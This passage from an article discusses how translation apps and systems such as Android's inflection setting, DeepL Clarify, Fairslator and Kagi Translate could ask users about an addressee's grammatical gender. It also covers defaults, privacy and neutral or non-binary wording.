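| Google's "ask" button | Types a question | Only if the user raises it | Languages not named |
| Apple Translate | Picks a gender for each person | Unclear, examples are nouns | No |
| Kagi Translate | Changes a setting | Yes | Not confirmed |

### Apps that know their user

An app that addresses its own user can ask once which grammatical gender the user wants and save the answer. With Android's grammatical inflection setting, the app passes that choice to Android, which displays the matching version of each message, or the default if there isn't one.

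An app could store three Polish versions of "You unsubscribed": the masculine *odsubskrybowałeś*, the feminine *odsubskrybowałaś* and the impersonal *odsubskrybowano*. The impersonal version makes a good default because it is correct for users who have never opened the settings. Apple's operating systems have a similar preference, called term of address, which lets apps choose wording to suit the user.

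A translator still has to write the versions, but only messages whose wording depends on the user's gender need more than one. If an app has 1,000 messages and 200 of them depend on the user's gender in Polish, the translator has to write 200 extra feminine versions. A translation system that accepts the addressee's gender could draft them, and a person could check them.

The setting describes the phone's user, so it shouldn't determine the forms for "you" when that user writes to someone else. The same applies to a gender stored by a chatbot. A chat app with translation could use both people's settings, applying the sender's to "I" and the recipient's to "you" in each message.

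### Would people answer?

Past experience with asking users is discouraging. Logovista sold an English–Japanese translation program from 1992 until at least 2012, and its developers put considerable effort into tools that let users resolve ambiguities by marking the structure of a sentence or choosing between translations of a word. Wright (2026) recalls in *The Logovista English–Japanese Machine Translation System* that users rarely used these tools and overwhelmingly preferred automatic translation, even when it was imperfect. Wright wrote most of the program's core engine, but gives no usage figures and relies partly on memory.

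Marking the structure of a sentence is much harder than answering "Are you talking to a man or a woman?", so the comparison may be too pessimistic. Logovista's customers were also in Japan and could presumably read Japanese well enough to notice a bad translation. Someone translating into a language they can't read has more reason to answer a question.

Early prototypes of Clarify took 20 seconds to produce questions, which DeepL reduced to about two seconds. DeepL also grouped related questions so that a user wouldn't have to give the same lawyer's gender repeatedly. Grouping would help even more with "you". Nearly half of the Arabic subtitles in the Microsoft team's sample depended on the addressee's gender, so asking about each one would mean almost 500 questions per 1,000 lines, even though a conversation between two people needs only two answers.

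A system should also ask only when the answer would change the translation. Fairslator does this by checking the output first. In Polish, it might have to check again after the user answers, because a user who chooses polite address may also have to choose between *pan* (for a man) and *pani* (for a woman), even if the familiar translation was the same for both.

Fairslator shows a translation before the user answers, so its question is easy to ignore. Users who ignore it keep the translation service's guess, which is usually masculine. Because the menu is optional, the default still disadvantages women. Showing neutral wording until the user answers would be fairer in languages where such wording is natural.

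### When the user has no answer

Someone writing to "Dr Nowak" may not know whether the doctor is a man or a woman. If the only options are "man" and "woman", the user will probably guess, and the software will treat the guess as a fact. An "I don't know" option solves this if it leads to wording that suits both. Clarify's third choice for "lawyer" works this way. The code in *go-kagi-translate* includes "unknown" as a value for the addressee's gender, but that may leave the choice to the model.

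A message to 10,000 customers has no single addressee, so "Are you talking to a man or a woman?" has no correct answer. The software should first ask whether the text is for one known person, a group or an unknown reader. For unknown readers, it could use a neutral phrase or a suitable plural, such as the masculine plural in Hebrew. If the company knows how each customer wants to be addressed, the company can request the masculine and feminine versions once and send each customer the right one.

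### Privacy and the third option

A list of customers' genders is personal information, and a record that a trans person changed their preference could be sensitive. Translating one letter doesn't require such a list, because the program can ask about the addressee, use the answer and delete it. The answer also adds little to what the translation company already has if the translated letter says *widziałaś*, since anyone who reads that word can tell the addressee's gender. Keeping a profile of someone across texts is a greater risk, which an app can reduce by storing the preference on the user's device.

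Companies make different promises about user data. Kagi states in Apple's app store that its translation app collects no data, though Apple attributes this statement to the developer. An app can also ask "How should we address you?" instead of "What is your gender?" and then store a grammatical preference that the user doesn't have to explain.

Translators that ask users about gender still need to offer more than two options. Fairslator's website lets users choose between men and women, Google offers feminine and masculine versions, and Apple lists neutral forms and non-binary people as future work. Kagi has a "neutral" setting, but people in a discussion on its forum understand the word differently.

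A user reported that Kagi translated "Dear bus drivers" into German as *Liebe Busfahrerinnen und Busfahrer*, which names women and men, and that switching to "neutral" changed nothing. The user wanted *Liebe Busfahrer\*innen*, where the asterisk also includes non-binary people. Another user replied that the ordinary masculine was already the neutral form in German. When the first user used the context box to ask for asterisks, Kagi produced *Liebe\*r Busfahrer\*in*, which addresses only one driver.

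A setting would be clearer if it described the wording it produces, such as "name women and men", "avoid gender" or "use an asterisk". Users who don't know the language would need a short explanation of each. For a non-binary person addressed politely in Polish, "avoid gender" is the most practical of the three, since Polish has no established third title.
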